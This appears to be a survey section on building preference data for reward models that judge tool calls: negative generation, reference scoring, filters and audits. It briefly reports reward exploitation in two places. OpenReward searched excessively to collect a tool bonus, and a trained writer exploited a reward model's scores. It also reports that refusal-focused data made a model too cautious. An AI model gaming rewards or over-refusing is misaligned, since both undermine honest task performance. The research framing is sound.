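*ToolWeave* also reports that its invented tools can match or surpass real web services as training material. Xu and colleagues, however, describe tools simulated by language models as prone to hallucination. They compare EnvFactory only with other systems that use programs, so their results don't show how much hallucination harms training. When Lyu and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to simulate the tools, the model they trained did no better than with Qwen3-30B. This suggests that Qwen3-30B was good enough, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either model hallucinated.

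### Who checks the data

Running a call catches misspelled tool names, missing arguments and requests that the tool rejects, but it can't show whether the user wanted the call. Hu, Wen and colleagues give the example of a shop customer who asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software would still accept a call that exchanges both. *APIGen* therefore checks the format of each example, runs the call, and then checks whether the meaning fits the request.

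Pipelines usually use a language model again to check meaning. *GenesisFunc* uses a judge to pick the best of four candidate dialogues, which helps only if at least one is good. Lyu and colleagues give their judge a list for each task that includes steps to complete, questions to ask the user and acts to avoid. A prohibited act, such as transcribing a recording longer than 90 seconds, reduces the reward to zero. They build the list partly from four attempts at the task by Qwen3-235B, and they drop the task if those attempts leave too many of the planned steps undone.

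People's role has shrunk to auditing samples of the data, and few projects report an audit. The two audits with a stated sample size both date from 2023.

| Dataset | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, training set | 100 dialogues | 94% usable |
| ToolAlpaca | 100 examples, one annotator | 88% of requests solvable, 92% of tool responses effective, 80% of actions and final answers accurate |

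With samples of 100, the true rate behind the 94% could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 98%, and the rate behind the 80% anywhere from 71% to 87%. The 80% is the most relevant figure for reward models, because if a developer used such examples as positives without further checks, about one pair in five could have a faulty answer labeled as the better one.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, so newer data probably contains fewer errors of this kind. But Lyu and colleagues report no human audit of their tasks. Xu and colleagues report success rates of 92.9% for building environments and 85% to 88% for generating dialogues. These rates presumably count outputs that passed the pipeline's own checks, so they don't measure how many mistakes those checks missed. Auditing a few hundred examples would take little effort compared with the rest of the work, and we think it is the most useful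 thing missing from these papers.

Running the tools in software produces rejected calls and corrections that could be valuable for reward modelling. When the environment rejects a call, Hu, Wen and colleagues keep the call and the error message in the record but do not train their model to imitate the call. The corrected call that follows can become a training target. Together, the two calls are close to a preference pair, although the project doesn't use them as one. Such material is fairly rare, as only 10.0% of the 34,772 candidate records contained an approved decision after a genuine error.

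### Reward models that learn when to search

The other major change is training reward models by reinforcement learning, which reduces the need for written records of tool calls. A model trained this way, such as OpenReward, makes its own tool calls instead of imitating written ones, so its dataset needs little more than questions, pairs of answers and labels.

Hu and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. To make pairs of positive and negative answers, they sampled documents from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. They then had a strong language model write a question about each document and answer it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document became the positive, and the other became the negative.

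In this design, the model is never told to make a mistake. The label depends on the assumption that the model answers better with the document. That is usually reasonable, but the model may already know enough to answer well without it, and then the two answers could be equally good.

During training, OpenReward can search Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. The Wikipedia index is a saved copy from 2018, so its results are real and repeatable but out of date for recent events. The reward for each attempt combines the verdict with the choice of tool:

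```
reward = verdict + 0.5 × tool choice,  if the verdict is right
reward = 0,                            if the verdict is wrong
```

A right verdict counts as 1, and so does a right choice of tool. The model judges each pair five times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the five. It divides the difference by the standard deviation to get the advantage, which determines how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt. Five attempts might turn out as follows:

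| Verdict | Tool choice | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 | +1.03 |
| Right | Right | 1.5 | +1.03 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.0 | +0.29 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1.18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1.18 |

When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus for tool choice even after a wrong verdict, the model began to search excessively, because it could collect part of the reward without judging well. When they removed the bonus and rewarded only the verdict, the model tended to stop searching and guess. Doubling the bonus made little difference, with accuracy of 86.9% against 89.6% for the standard version in that comparison.

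On test pairs made in the same way as the training pairs, OpenReward chose the labelled answer 91.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of four general-purpose language models that Hu and colleagues prompted to use tools, scored 63.2%. RM-R1, a reward model that reasons in writing but has no tools, is a more informative comparison. Its accuracy was 54.2% as released and 68.0% after training on OpenReward's pairs. This training therefore closed more than a third of the gap between the released RM-R1 and OpenReward without any searching. RM-R1 may have learned either to assess such answers better or to recognise the style of an answer written from a document.

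OpenReward's advantage was much smaller on PandaLM and RewardBench, two established tests with pairs from other sources. It averaged 78.5%, compared with 70.5% for RM-R1 and 78.1% for RRM-7B, another reward model without tools. RRM-7B, the strongest competitor, nearly matched OpenReward's accuracy but was trained on 420,000 examples, about fifteen times as many.

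## Ways of producing a wrong answer

A reward model that makes its own tool calls can do without written tool-use records, but it still needs a wrong answer to set against every right one. A good negative meets four requirements:

1. It is really wrong. Otherwise, training lowers the score of an acceptable answer.
2. It is wrong in a way the reward model should notice. An error that no available evidence could reveal teaches only guessing, and an error that ordinary software would reject doesn't need a reward model.
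3. Nothing but the error separates it from the positive. Any other difference can become a surface pattern.
4. It resembles the errors the reward model will meet in use, which mostly come from models trying to answer correctly.

The weather request from the first section shows how these pull against each other. The tool has rejected the name "Lisbon", and the correct call gives the city as "Lisboa" and asks for 1 day. Here are four candidates for the worse call:

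| Worse call | Really wrong? | Should the reward model notice? | Only the error differs? | Would a model make this mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lisboa", 2 days | Doubtful, since a two-day forecast includes the first day | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably |
| "Porto", 1 day | Yes | Yes, from the request | Yes | Rarely |
| No city, 1 day | Yes | The tool would reject it anyway | No, the call is also shorter | Sometimes |
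| "Lisbon", 1 day | Yes | Yes, from the error message | Yes | Yes |

The more a wrong call differs from the correct one, the less likely it is to turn out to be acceptable, so its label is more reliable, but the mistake is also less realistic. The repeated "Lisbon" does well on all four criteria, but it requires an error message, which most conversations don't contain.

For TARA, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write a negative answer "indistinguishable" from the positive one. To train a reward model that uses tools, the two answers should ideally look alike to a reader without tools and differ to a reader with the right tool. The instruction often failed by that standard. A text-only reward model trained on the Calculator pairs alone ranked 98.05% of the test pairs correctly, and Themis, which had a calculator, ranked 98.70% correctly, a difference of one pair in 154. The text-only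 model may have checked the sums itself or picked up something in the wording. As Li and colleagues describe it, the instruction also covered only resemblance, so GPT-4 had to decide what kind of mistake to make and whether a tool could expose it.

### Asking for a mistake, or making one by rule

The simplest method is to give a language model the question and the correct answer and ask it for a wrong version of the answer. The model introduces an error at one point and then rewrites everything that depends on it. In the grape problem, changing Karlee's 36 remaining strawberries to 34 also changes the total from 96 to 94, so the wrong solution is still internally consistent.

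The typical failure is vagueness. Asked for a wrong answer about the capital of Australia, a model might write "Sydney", which a search can refute. It might instead write that the capital is an important political centre, which is true, so a search can't refute it. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in passages that a language model wrote to train a search system, which were supposed to look relevant to a query without answering it. When a second model compared their content, some passages blended in with real documents and others formed separate groups. Generic background text made up 89% of the passages in separate groups and 64% of those that blended in. Changes to a specific detail, such as a person or a date, were more common among the passages that blended in.

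A program can produce a wrong answer by changing one argument in a correct tool call to a different value of the same type. For example, a call to book a table for 4 people at 19:00 becomes a call for 5 people at 19:00. This takes almost no compute, and the program can record exactly what it changed. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) altered correct calls in three ways that a program could carry out: removing a required argument, giving an argument an incorrect value, and dropping one or more calls from a response that needed several.

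Rules take no account of meaning, so the answers they produce are sometimes still correct. A rule that deletes "units: metric" produces an acceptable call if metric is the tool's default. A rule that changes the 36 strawberries to 34 but leaves the total at 96 produces a "wrong" solution that ends in the right answer. Deletion also makes the wrong call always the shorter one, so a reward model can learn to prefer longer calls. Mixing deletions with changes of value reduces that problem, and adding unnecessary arguments to some calls would reduce it further.

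### Breaking one requirement of the question

Zhang and colleagues designed a method, CausalNeg, to replace the vague request for something wrong with a specific one. They treat relevance as a list of conditions that must all hold:

```
relevant = r1 and r2 and ... and rK
negative = exactly one r is false, and all the others are true
```

If a query has five conditions, the ideal negative meets four of them. That keeps it close to the positive, and the pipeline has a record of what is wrong with it. The method takes two language model calls per query.

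1. The model reads the query and a relevant document. It states what the query asks for, how the document supplies it and what would count as an answer.
2. In the same call, it breaks this reasoning into four to eight points and marks the critical ones. For each critical point it proposes two or three ways to break it, such as swapping the entity, shifting to a neighbouring topic or violating a limit of time or place.
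3. In the second call, the model writes one passage for each proposal. It also sees three real passages that don't answer the query, and it should preferably rewrite one of those, so that the result keeps the style and the untidiness of real text.
4. It records which point each passage breaks and how.

The same procedure could produce wrong tool calls. Suppose a user asks for direct flights from Oslo to Rome on 3 May, cheapest first. The request sets conditions on the cities, date, number of stops and sort order. Breaking only the condition on stops gives a call that allows one stop but is otherwise correct. A model might well make that mistake, and a reader can identify it by comparing the call with the request.

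However, CausalNeg would have to be adapted for this purpose, because its prompt forbids passages that answer the query in any form, even incorrectly. A passage naming Sydney as Australia's capital would break this rule, but a fact-checking reward model needs passages like that. Zhang and colleagues report better search results with CausalNeg, but they tested it only on retrieval and combined it with a change to the training objective.

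The method can go wrong when it lists the conditions. If the flight service already sorts by price, a call that leaves out the sorting does everything the user asked, but the pipeline would still label it wrong. Conditions also depend on each other. Choosing the wrong tool usually means supplying different arguments too, so the negative differs from the positive in several places.

### Answering a different question well

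Another way to avoid clumsy mistakes is to never ask the model for a wrong answer. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer a user's question as well as it could. They then asked it to write a modified question, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a high-quality answer to that. They used the second answer as the wrong answer to the original question.

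For a tool call, the modified request might ask about the weekend's weather instead of tomorrow's. The correct call for the weekend then serves as a wrong answer to the original request. It has a valid format and sensible values, and because the model was asked for a correct call both times, the wrong answer can't be recognized by careless mistakes.

Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a judge, a model that reads two answers, writes a comparison and names the better one, so their evidence is more relevant to reward models than most. They took 20,582 reasoning questions from real users and had Mixtral 8x22B, an open language model, write both answers. A model then wrote 15 judgments for each pair. Wang and colleagues kept one that agreed with the label and dropped the pair if none did. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgments, used the improved model to write new ones,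 and repeated the process.

On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 75.4% before training to 88.3% after five rounds. They also tested the plainer method of asking for a bad answer directly, with one round of training on the same questions:

| Source of the negatives | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 75.4% |
| Bad answers on request | 80.7% |
| Good answers to a modified question | 83.8% |

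Asking directly thus achieved a little over 60% of the gain. The 3-point difference between the methods is probably real, since other first-round results in the paper for what seems to be the same setup are 83.5% and 83.9%. But it is a single comparison on general questions that didn't involve tools.

The typical failure is a modified question with the same answer as the original. In one example from Wang and colleagues' data, the user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35%, with almost identical working. According to the judgment, both are free of errors, but the one that uses the phrase "percentage difference" is better. The other answer opens with "percentage increase", which is arguably the more exact term. A model trained on this record learns to choose between correct answers by their wording. The filter is unlikely to remove such pairs,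 because a judge guessing at random would almost always agree with the label at least once in 15 attempts.

Another drawback for reward models that check answers with tools is that every statement in the negative may be true, since it is a good answer to a different question. For example, a calculator would confirm the solution from the second section in which Karlee gives fruit to only one friend. Negatives like this teach a reward model to check whether an answer fits the question, but not to use a calculator or a search engine.

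### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

The methods above all use an existing model or program, but Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model specifically to write wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They call these solutions plausible negative samples in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*.

They began with a reward model, which they trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained the writer, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. It wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward according to three cases:

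```
valid format, wrong answer:    1 + 0.5 × plausibility + 0.5 × reasoning
valid format, correct answer:  0.5 × reasoning
invalid format:                −1
```

Plausibility is the reward model's score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The reasoning score, on the same scale, comes from a language model that judges, among other things, whether the steps are relevant and support the conclusion. A wrong solution with perfect scores on both earns 2, while a correct one earns at most 0.5, so even a clumsy wrong solution earns more than a flawless correct one.

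Without the format condition, the writer could leave out the final answer or put it where the checking program can't find it, and the solution would count as wrong without containing a mistake. Di and colleagues therefore require, among other things, a final answer in the expected place and real calculations leading up to it.

In one published example, the reward model scored the correct solution 3.21, the plausible wrong one 3.34, and an ordinary wrong answer to the same problem −3.13. When a language model sorted the errors by type, most were false facts and misstated theorems or definitions. For example, a solution might calculate the volume of a cone as half the base area times the height, instead of a third, and then do the rest of the calculation correctly.

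Di and colleagues present this as a strength because such errors are hard to spot, but it has a drawback for training a reward model. The ordinary wrong answers in their comparison mostly contained errors of logic, so their writer produces a different mix of mistakes from what a reward model would usually encounter. The writer also learns which answers one particular reward model scores highly. On pairs built from a separate set of problems, that reward model picked the correct solution 81% of the time, which leaves many errors for the writer to exploit. Di and colleagues had to round its scores into coarse steps to discourage the writer from optimizing for small increases.

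The method also needs problems with answers that a program can check. It therefore works for arithmetic and many tool calls with a known correct form, but not for long answers to open questions.

### When the right response is not a tool call

Sometimes the user has left out a detail that the tool needs, or no available tool can do the job. The model should then ask for the missing detail or decline. To teach a reward model to recognise these cases, the training data must include wrong answers that call a tool anyway.

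Ross and colleagues produced such data by changing the question. They started from existing datasets of requests with correct calls, using *APIGen* for the training set. Mixtral 8x22B removed the requests that a model could answer from memory and turned each remaining one into three versions:

| Version of the request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Call the tool |
| Without a detail that the tool requires | Ask for the detail |
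| A related request that the tool can't meet | Decline |

For each version, Mixtral also wrote the wrong responses, including a direct answer with invented information. If the user asks for a student's grades and the only tool looks up student records, the correct response is to decline, and calling the records tool is a plausible mistake.

To make the second version, a program chose one required argument. Mixtral then rewrote the request without that argument and wrote a question asking for it. Dividing the work this way meant Mixtral didn't have to study the tool's specification, and Ross and colleagues found that it greatly improved quality. They left out tools with only one required argument, because removing it would leave an empty request such as "What is the current stock price?"

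Changing the request instead of the answer makes tool calls, questions and refusals each correct for some requests and wrong for others, so a reward model can't infer the label from the type of response alone. Direct answers, however, are always wrong in this dataset because every request needs a tool. A reward model trained only on this data could learn to mark down any direct answer, including a correct reply to "What is two plus two?" Adding pairs in which the direct answer is the better one would correct this.

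Ross and colleagues trained answering models, not reward models. Their results show how easily such data can make a model too cautious. The figures below are for their version with eight billion parameters:

| Training | Right choice of response | Correct tool calls on a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use data | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| With the new examples, correct responses only | 68.2% | 57.5% |
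| With preference pairs | 70.0% | 62.5% |

Training on correct responses alone made the model better at refraining from tool calls but worse at making them. Training on the preference pairs avoided this loss, though a version half the size recovered only part of it. The pairs also included more requests that needed a tool call, along with the altered calls described earlier, so the wrong answers may not be the only reason for the improvement. Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 92% of the requests and 94% of the responses were sound.

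In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models to judge answers based on retrieved documents. They built the training pairs from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries with passages that help to answer them. They looked for the full document behind each helpful passage and treated the query as unanswerable if any of those documents was missing from their collection. The remaining documents were often on the right topic, which makes declining to answer a harder decision than it would be with irrelevant ones.

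Several open models then answered the queries, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers. For answerable queries, the positive addresses the question and agrees with the documents, while the negative fails on one of these points. For unanswerable queries, the positive declines and the negative tries to answer. These are collected negatives, since no model was told to answer wrongly. Coman and colleagues also balanced how often each model's answers appeared as positives and negatives, so that the reward model could not do well just by recognising a good model's style.

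Their largest reward model, trained on only 4,000 pairs, scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of judging answers against documents. The best existing reward model, trained on 80,000 general pairs, scored 59.7%. The difference was largest for unanswerable questions, on which their model scored 81.6% and the existing one scored 23.2%.

There is also evidence that the answers alone did not reveal the labels. When Coman and colleagues trained the models without the documents, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 77–83% to 51–55%, close to guessing. They selected the training pairs for that test by a slightly different rule, so the comparison isn't exact. On a second public benchmark, their models scored at best 63.1%, against 74.1% for the general ones. They argue that this benchmark hardly depends on the documents, and their models improved on it when they removed the documents. The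 labels remain a weak point because they come from a single language model and nobody compared them with human judgments.

### Evidence that near-misses teach more

One reason to prefer near-misses is that, under the loss function in the first section, a pair has almost no further effect once the model separates its two answers by a wide margin. Two experiments tested this idea directly, but they trained models to answer questions instead of training reward models.

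Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied multiple-choice questions with a design they call Likra. They made two copies of a language model, trained one on correct answers and the other on wrong answers, and scored each option by comparing the two:

```
score = log P(answer | question), from the copy trained on correct answers
      − log P(answer | question), from the copy trained on wrong answers
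```

An option scores well if the first copy assigns it a high probability and the second assigns it a low one. Because the copies train separately, Hamdan and Yuret could change only the wrong answers. They used Mistral-7B, an open language model, and school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", whose correct answer is table salt.

| Wrong answers used in training | Example | Accuracy |
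|---|---|---|
| None, correct answers only | | 66.3% |
| Text from an unrelated test | "is playing the piano" | About 70% |
| Wrong options from other science questions | "reduce the energy requirements" | In between |
| Wrong options from the same question | "salt water" | 81.2% |

Near-misses therefore added about 15 points and unrelated text about 4. The improvement also came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that so few examples can't have taught the model much science and must have brought out knowledge it already had.

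The second copy may instead have learned what exam writers' wrong options look like, because the wrong options in training and in the test came from the same kind of exam. The same concern applies to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, on which accuracy rose from 84.7% to 96.3%. A language model wrote that test's wrong endings, and they may share a recognisable style. The experiment shows that wrong answers help most when they resemble the ones in the test. This supports the fourth requirement at least as strongly as it supports near-misses in general.

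Di and colleagues used their plausible wrong solutions in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains an answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the one in the first section, with this score in place of the reward model's:

```
score = β × log( P(answer) under the model in training
                 / P(answer) under the starting model )
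```

Here β is a constant that controls how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. The shared form makes it reasonable to expect some of the results to carry over to reward models. Di and colleagues began with models that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics, and they compared plausible wrong solutions with ordinary ones. The averages below cover seven tests, five of them in mathematics:

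| Model | Before the pairs | With ordinary wrong solutions | With plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These figures are higher than the averages that Di and colleagues report, which divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The gains over the starting models are between 0.3 and 0.6 points, which are hard to reconcile with the 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract and could easily be due to chance.

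Plausible wrong solutions have a larger advantage over ordinary ones, at 0.9 to 5.0 points, but part of it comes from unusually low scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama both scored 21.2% on it after training on ordinary wrong solutions. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the cause is probably something other than a lack of scientific knowledge, such as the format of the answers. When GPQA is excluded, Llama scores slightly higher with ordinary wrong solutions (28.5 against 27.8), while Qwen2.5-3B still scores clearly higher with plausible ones.

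Di and colleagues also removed parts of the writer's reward one at a time and used the resulting solutions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without the earlier reinforcement learning. The model averaged 33.3 on the mathematics tests before training and 34.5 after training with the full method. Without the reward for plausibility, the average fell to 32.3, below the starting point. When the solutions no longer had to be wrong, it fell to 27.0. For this model, correct solutions among the negatives did much more harm than implausible ones.

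## Checking wrong answers before training

Correct answers can do harm if they are included among the negatives, so a pipeline has to establish that a negative is wrong before checking whether the question is hard enough to be useful. Li, Chai and colleagues based TARA's filters on the form of the records, so the filters don't establish that an answer is wrong or that a question is hard enough. Other projects run the answer, compare it with a reference, have several models vote on it or ask people to read it. Any of these checks can mark an acceptable answer as wrong.

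### Running the answer

Few tool calls come with tests like those for TARA's programming tasks, so developers usually compare a call's behavior with that of the reference, the call that the dataset records as correct.

A call that only looks something up can be checked by its output, because it changes nothing else. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, runs each reference call and checks whether the agent obtained an identical output. A flight search that states the default currency therefore matches one that omits it. But a search for the wrong date would also match if neither that date nor the correct one had any flights. T1-Bench also requires the agent's calls to contain the reference's arguments before a conversation counts as a success.

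If a call changes something, such as an order, a program can compare the final state of the database with the expected one. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the full records of 496 attempts at tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official automatic verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), they disagreed on 40 of 200. Some attempts there failed because of punctuation, or because the program compared details unrelated to the request.

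In a task from another benchmark, a customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations. The expected answer was $1,628, which included flights the customer was cancelling, so the attempt was marked as a failure. A pipeline that collects failed attempts as negatives would label this correct answer wrong. Eight of the 11 disagreements on that benchmark were successes marked as failures, and the other three were failures marked as successes. In one of those three, the agent transferred a customer to a human without returning any orders, and the attempt passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

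### Scoring calls against a reference

Comparing the text of two calls takes less work than running them. Li, Tu and colleagues used this method to build the training data for Qwen ToolRM. They took conversations from seven function-calling datasets, including APIGen, APIGen-MT and ToolAlpaca, and cut them after each assistant message. This gave about 119,000 excerpts, each ending in a recorded response that could serve as a reference.

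The references were checked first. Their calls had to be readable, match the tool descriptions, contain no duplicates and not lead to an error in the next message. All 60,000 *APIGen* tasks passed, but only 2,510 of ToolAlpaca's 4,098 did.

Five models then responded to the same conversations: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Qwen models of different strengths. They were all trying to answer correctly, so the wrong responses are collected negatives. A fixed rule scored each response between 0 and 1:

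```
similarity of two calls = arguments with the same name and value
                          / all argument names found in either call

score of a response = average over the reference calls of the highest
                      similarity to any of the model's calls to that tool
```

A reference call contributes 0 if the model never called that tool. The whole response scores 0 if it has a different number of calls from the reference or contains identical calls. If neither the response nor the reference contains a call, the score is 1. Li, Tu and colleagues discard responses that a program can't read, because they want the score to reflect the content of a call more than its format.

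Suppose a user asks for flights from Oslo to Rome on 3 May and the current weather in Rome. The reference answer has two calls: a flight search with three arguments (origin, destination and date) and a weather call with one (the city).

| Response | Flight call | Weather call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same calls in the opposite order | 3/3 | 1/1 | 1 |
| Flight date is 4 May | 2/3 | 1/1 | 0.83 |
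| Flight call also gives the default currency | 3/4 | 1/1 | 0.88 |
| Flight call also gives the default currency and number of passengers | 3/5 | 1/1 | 0.80 |
| Weather call uses the wrong tool | 3/3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No weather call | Not compared | Not compared | 0 |

If the reference is right, a score of 1 is good evidence that a response's calls are right, because they must match the reference's calls except in order and capitalization. A lower score is much weaker evidence that a response is wrong.

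The response that includes the default currency does exactly what the user asked. But the extra argument lowers its flight call's similarity score to 3/4, so the response scores below an exact copy of the reference. If the two form a preference pair, this correct response is mislabelled as the wrong answer, and the reward model learns to penalise a harmless addition.

The problem is even worse for the response with two default values, which is correct but scores 0.80, while the search for the wrong day scores 0.83. Li, Tu and colleagues can pair any two responses to the same conversation that have different scores, even if neither matches the reference. If these two were paired, the correct response would be the negative, and the reward model would learn to prefer a search for flights on a day when the user isn't travelling.

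The score of 0 for a missing call can also be too harsh. A model might search for flights first and check the weather in its next message. The rule gives the first message the same score as a response that calls two irrelevant tools. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, acknowledges that making independent calls one after another can be correct.

Qwen ToolRM may have learned to penalise extra arguments from the scoring rule. Li, Tu and colleagues print an example in which it prefers a call without redundant arguments, and they say that this follows their evaluation criteria. The written criteria penalise unnecessary calls and invented information but don't mention unnecessary arguments, whereas the scoring rule penalises every unnecessary argument. A single example can't show how strong the preference is, and Li, Tu and colleagues don't estimate how many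 of their negatives are acceptable.

### When several calls are right

A reference records one way of meeting a request, so even a reference without errors can leave out most of the acceptable alternatives. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can look up two unrelated facts in either order, and that an argument such as the maximum number of results can take many values without making the call wrong. Names can also vary, and a longer task can be completed in different ways.

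One remedy is to loosen the comparison. AuditKIT has a setting that requires every argument in the reference but allows extra ones. This would accept the default currency, but it would also accept a maximum price the user never mentioned. AuditKIT also lets a reference list several valid routes, which helps with the alternatives someone has thought of.

*UniToolCall* (2026), a project that combines tool-use datasets and tests, looks for an exact match first. If there is none, it accepts a call whose text scores at least 0.7 against the reference on ROUGE-L, a measure of similarity based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Similar text is a poor guide to whether a call is right. For example, the correct call might book a table for 4 people at 19:00, and a wrong call might differ only in booking for 5. If the program splits each call into eight words and numbers, seven of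 them match in order, so the similarity is 0.875 and the wrong call would pass.

Xu and colleagues' pipeline is more selective in that, after choosing the best of several attempts at a task, it marks the arguments whose values don't affect correctness so that a later comparison can ignore them. When they trained models by reinforcement learning, they combined this comparison of calls with a comparison of the final database state. Weighting the two equally produced the best result on BFCL, 41.4%, and using either alone did worse. This is evidence for combining checks, although it comes from training models to make calls, not from training a reward model.

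A language model can also decide whether two calls are equivalent. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to check whether the calls use the same tool, have equivalent values, such as "NYC" and "New York", and would give the user the same result.

*LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) also allows for mistakes in the reference. Whenever the model being trained makes a call that differs from the reference, Qwen3-32B compares the two and gives one of four verdicts. *LoopTool* uses these verdicts to clean data for a model that makes calls, but they would also suit preference pairs.

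| Verdict | What Zhang, Jiao and colleagues do | What a reward-model pipeline could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's call is wrong | Keep the question for more training | Use the model's call as the negative |
| The reference is wrong | Replace it with the model's call | Use the reference as the negative |
| Both are correct | Keep the question only if the model was unsure | Make no pair |
| Both are wrong | Discard the question | Make no pair |

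The judge can prevent mislabelled negatives by ruling that both answers are correct, so it needs to recognise when a difference between them is harmless. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that judges are bad at this when the difference is a default value. Seven judge models assessed the arguments of tool calls one at a time, and the researchers set each judge's passing score so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments. On the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built for IBM ToolRM, the judges accepted correct default values that the user had not mentioned between 14 and 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation.

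The judges had the information they needed, because the tool descriptions they saw stated the defaults. They also had no statistical reason to distrust default values, since 77% of those in the test were correct, compared with 75% of the values from the conversation. A judge that reviews the flight search with the extra currency may therefore repeat the scoring rule's mistake. Ma and colleagues tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and two specialised scoring models, so the strongest current models may do better.

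Ma and colleagues also found a partial remedy, in which a separate model reads the whole conversation without seeing the proposed value, then writes down the value it expects and where that value comes from. The judge reads this note before giving its score. In 142 cases where the model wrote that the default applied, the judges' acceptance of the correct default rose to between 73% and 88%. The method still assumes one expected value per argument, and Ma and colleagues warn that it can lead a judge to reject another correct value.

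### Choosing questions of useful difficulty

Some answers known to be wrong still aren't worth training on. Li, Tu and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the scores of its five sampled responses. They dropped questions if all the responses scored 1, because that left nothing to compare. They also dropped questions if none scored 1, reasoning that the conversation or the reference was probably faulty.

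The second condition means the difficulty filter also checks the reference answer. But it removes sound questions that are too hard for all five models, and it misses a faulty reference answer if even one model makes the same mistake as the dataset.

The filter is most likely to keep questions where about half the responses match the reference. If each response matches with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of keeping the question is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. That is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.9 and 5% when p is 0.99. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the filter probably removes more than this.

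The filter can't separate real difficulty from harmless variation. If all five models answer an easy question correctly, but each has a 20% chance of writing out a default value, then each has a 0.8 probability of an exact match, and the filter keeps the question about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Every pair built from that question has an acceptable answer as the negative. Removing the questions that every model gets right could therefore raise the share of mislabelled negatives, unless the calls are first compared with a better method.

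Li, Tu and colleagues chose 30,000 pairs from the remaining responses. They grouped the candidate pairs by source dataset and by the gap between the two scores. Seven sources and ten equal ranges of the gap make up to 70 groups. Their program takes all the pairs in the smallest groups, then divides the remaining places as evenly as possible among the larger ones. If all 70 groups were large enough, each would supply about 430 pairs.

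Within a group, the program prioritizes complex tasks. Complexity is the number of calls in the reference plus the number of arguments, so the request about Oslo and Rome has a complexity of 2 + 4 = 6. The finished dataset has an average complexity of 5.83. The dataset excludes tasks above 50 because the model would have trouble evaluating them within the length limit.

Balancing the score gaps gives the reward model both obvious and subtle comparisons. It also ensures that the data includes pairs with very small gaps, some of which have the least reliable labels. For example, the pair in which an answer with a wrong date scores higher than one with two harmless defaults has a gap of only 0.03.

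### What the selected pairs taught

To test the result, Li, Tu and colleagues built TRBench-BFCL, a benchmark of 2,983 pairs from 1,397 BFCL tasks. The wrong calls come from seven strong models that attempted those tasks. A model that compares two responses has to pick the correct one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Order makes no difference for a model that scores each response separately, so guessing would score 50%.

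Training on the 30,000 pairs improved all four models that Li, Tu and colleagues tried. A four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained the most, rising 14.28 points from 57.6% to 71.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 64.2%. In the version of the paper they published at the ACL conference in July 2026, the largest gain is 17.94 points.

The advantage over existing reward models was smaller. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which was trained on 2.4 million pairs covering dialogue, code and mathematics, scored 71.2%, though its format gave it the easier test. On tasks with several turns, it scored 61.2%, compared with 52.1% for the best Qwen ToolRM.

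The results on those longer tasks are still the best evidence that Qwen ToolRM learned more than its scoring rule. BFCL scores these tasks by the state of a simulator and the tools' responses, not by matching arguments, and training raised the model's accuracy on them from 33.5% to 52.1%. The labels may also contain mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks from a later version of BFCL, which had officially marked 25 as failures, 20 of them because of a mismatch in the simulator's state. They found that these mismatches included both real failures and irrelevant differences.

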